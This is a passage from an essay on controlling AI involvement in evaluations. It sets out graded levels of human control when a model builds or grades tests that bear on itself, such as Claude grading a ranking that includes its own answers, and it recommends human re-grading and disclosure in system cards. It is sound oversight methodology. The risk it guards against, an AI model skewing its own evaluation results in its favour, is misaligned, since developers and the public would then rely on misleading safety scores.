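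Researchers should move to the next stricter level of control when the result favours the model under study and the model's own work could have produced the advantage. They can relax the controls a little when the result is unfavourable to the model, unless the developer wants a low score, as in a test of dangerous abilities.

The human grading in the table is close to what Anthropic recommends. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts and to document test configurations so that others can reproduce the results.

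By this rule, Flynn's ranking needed a medium level of control. Publishing human grades for the answers from Claude, Grok and GPT-OSS-120B beside Claude's own grades would have met most of that requirement. Each system answered eight questions, and two people could probably grade the 24 answers in a day.

A developer deciding whether to release a model runs hundreds of evaluations, too many to build without help from its own models. It can identify the few results that would stop the release if they came out differently, and have people or an outside group rebuild only those tests. Its own models can keep helping with the others if the developer lists in the system card which tests they helped build.
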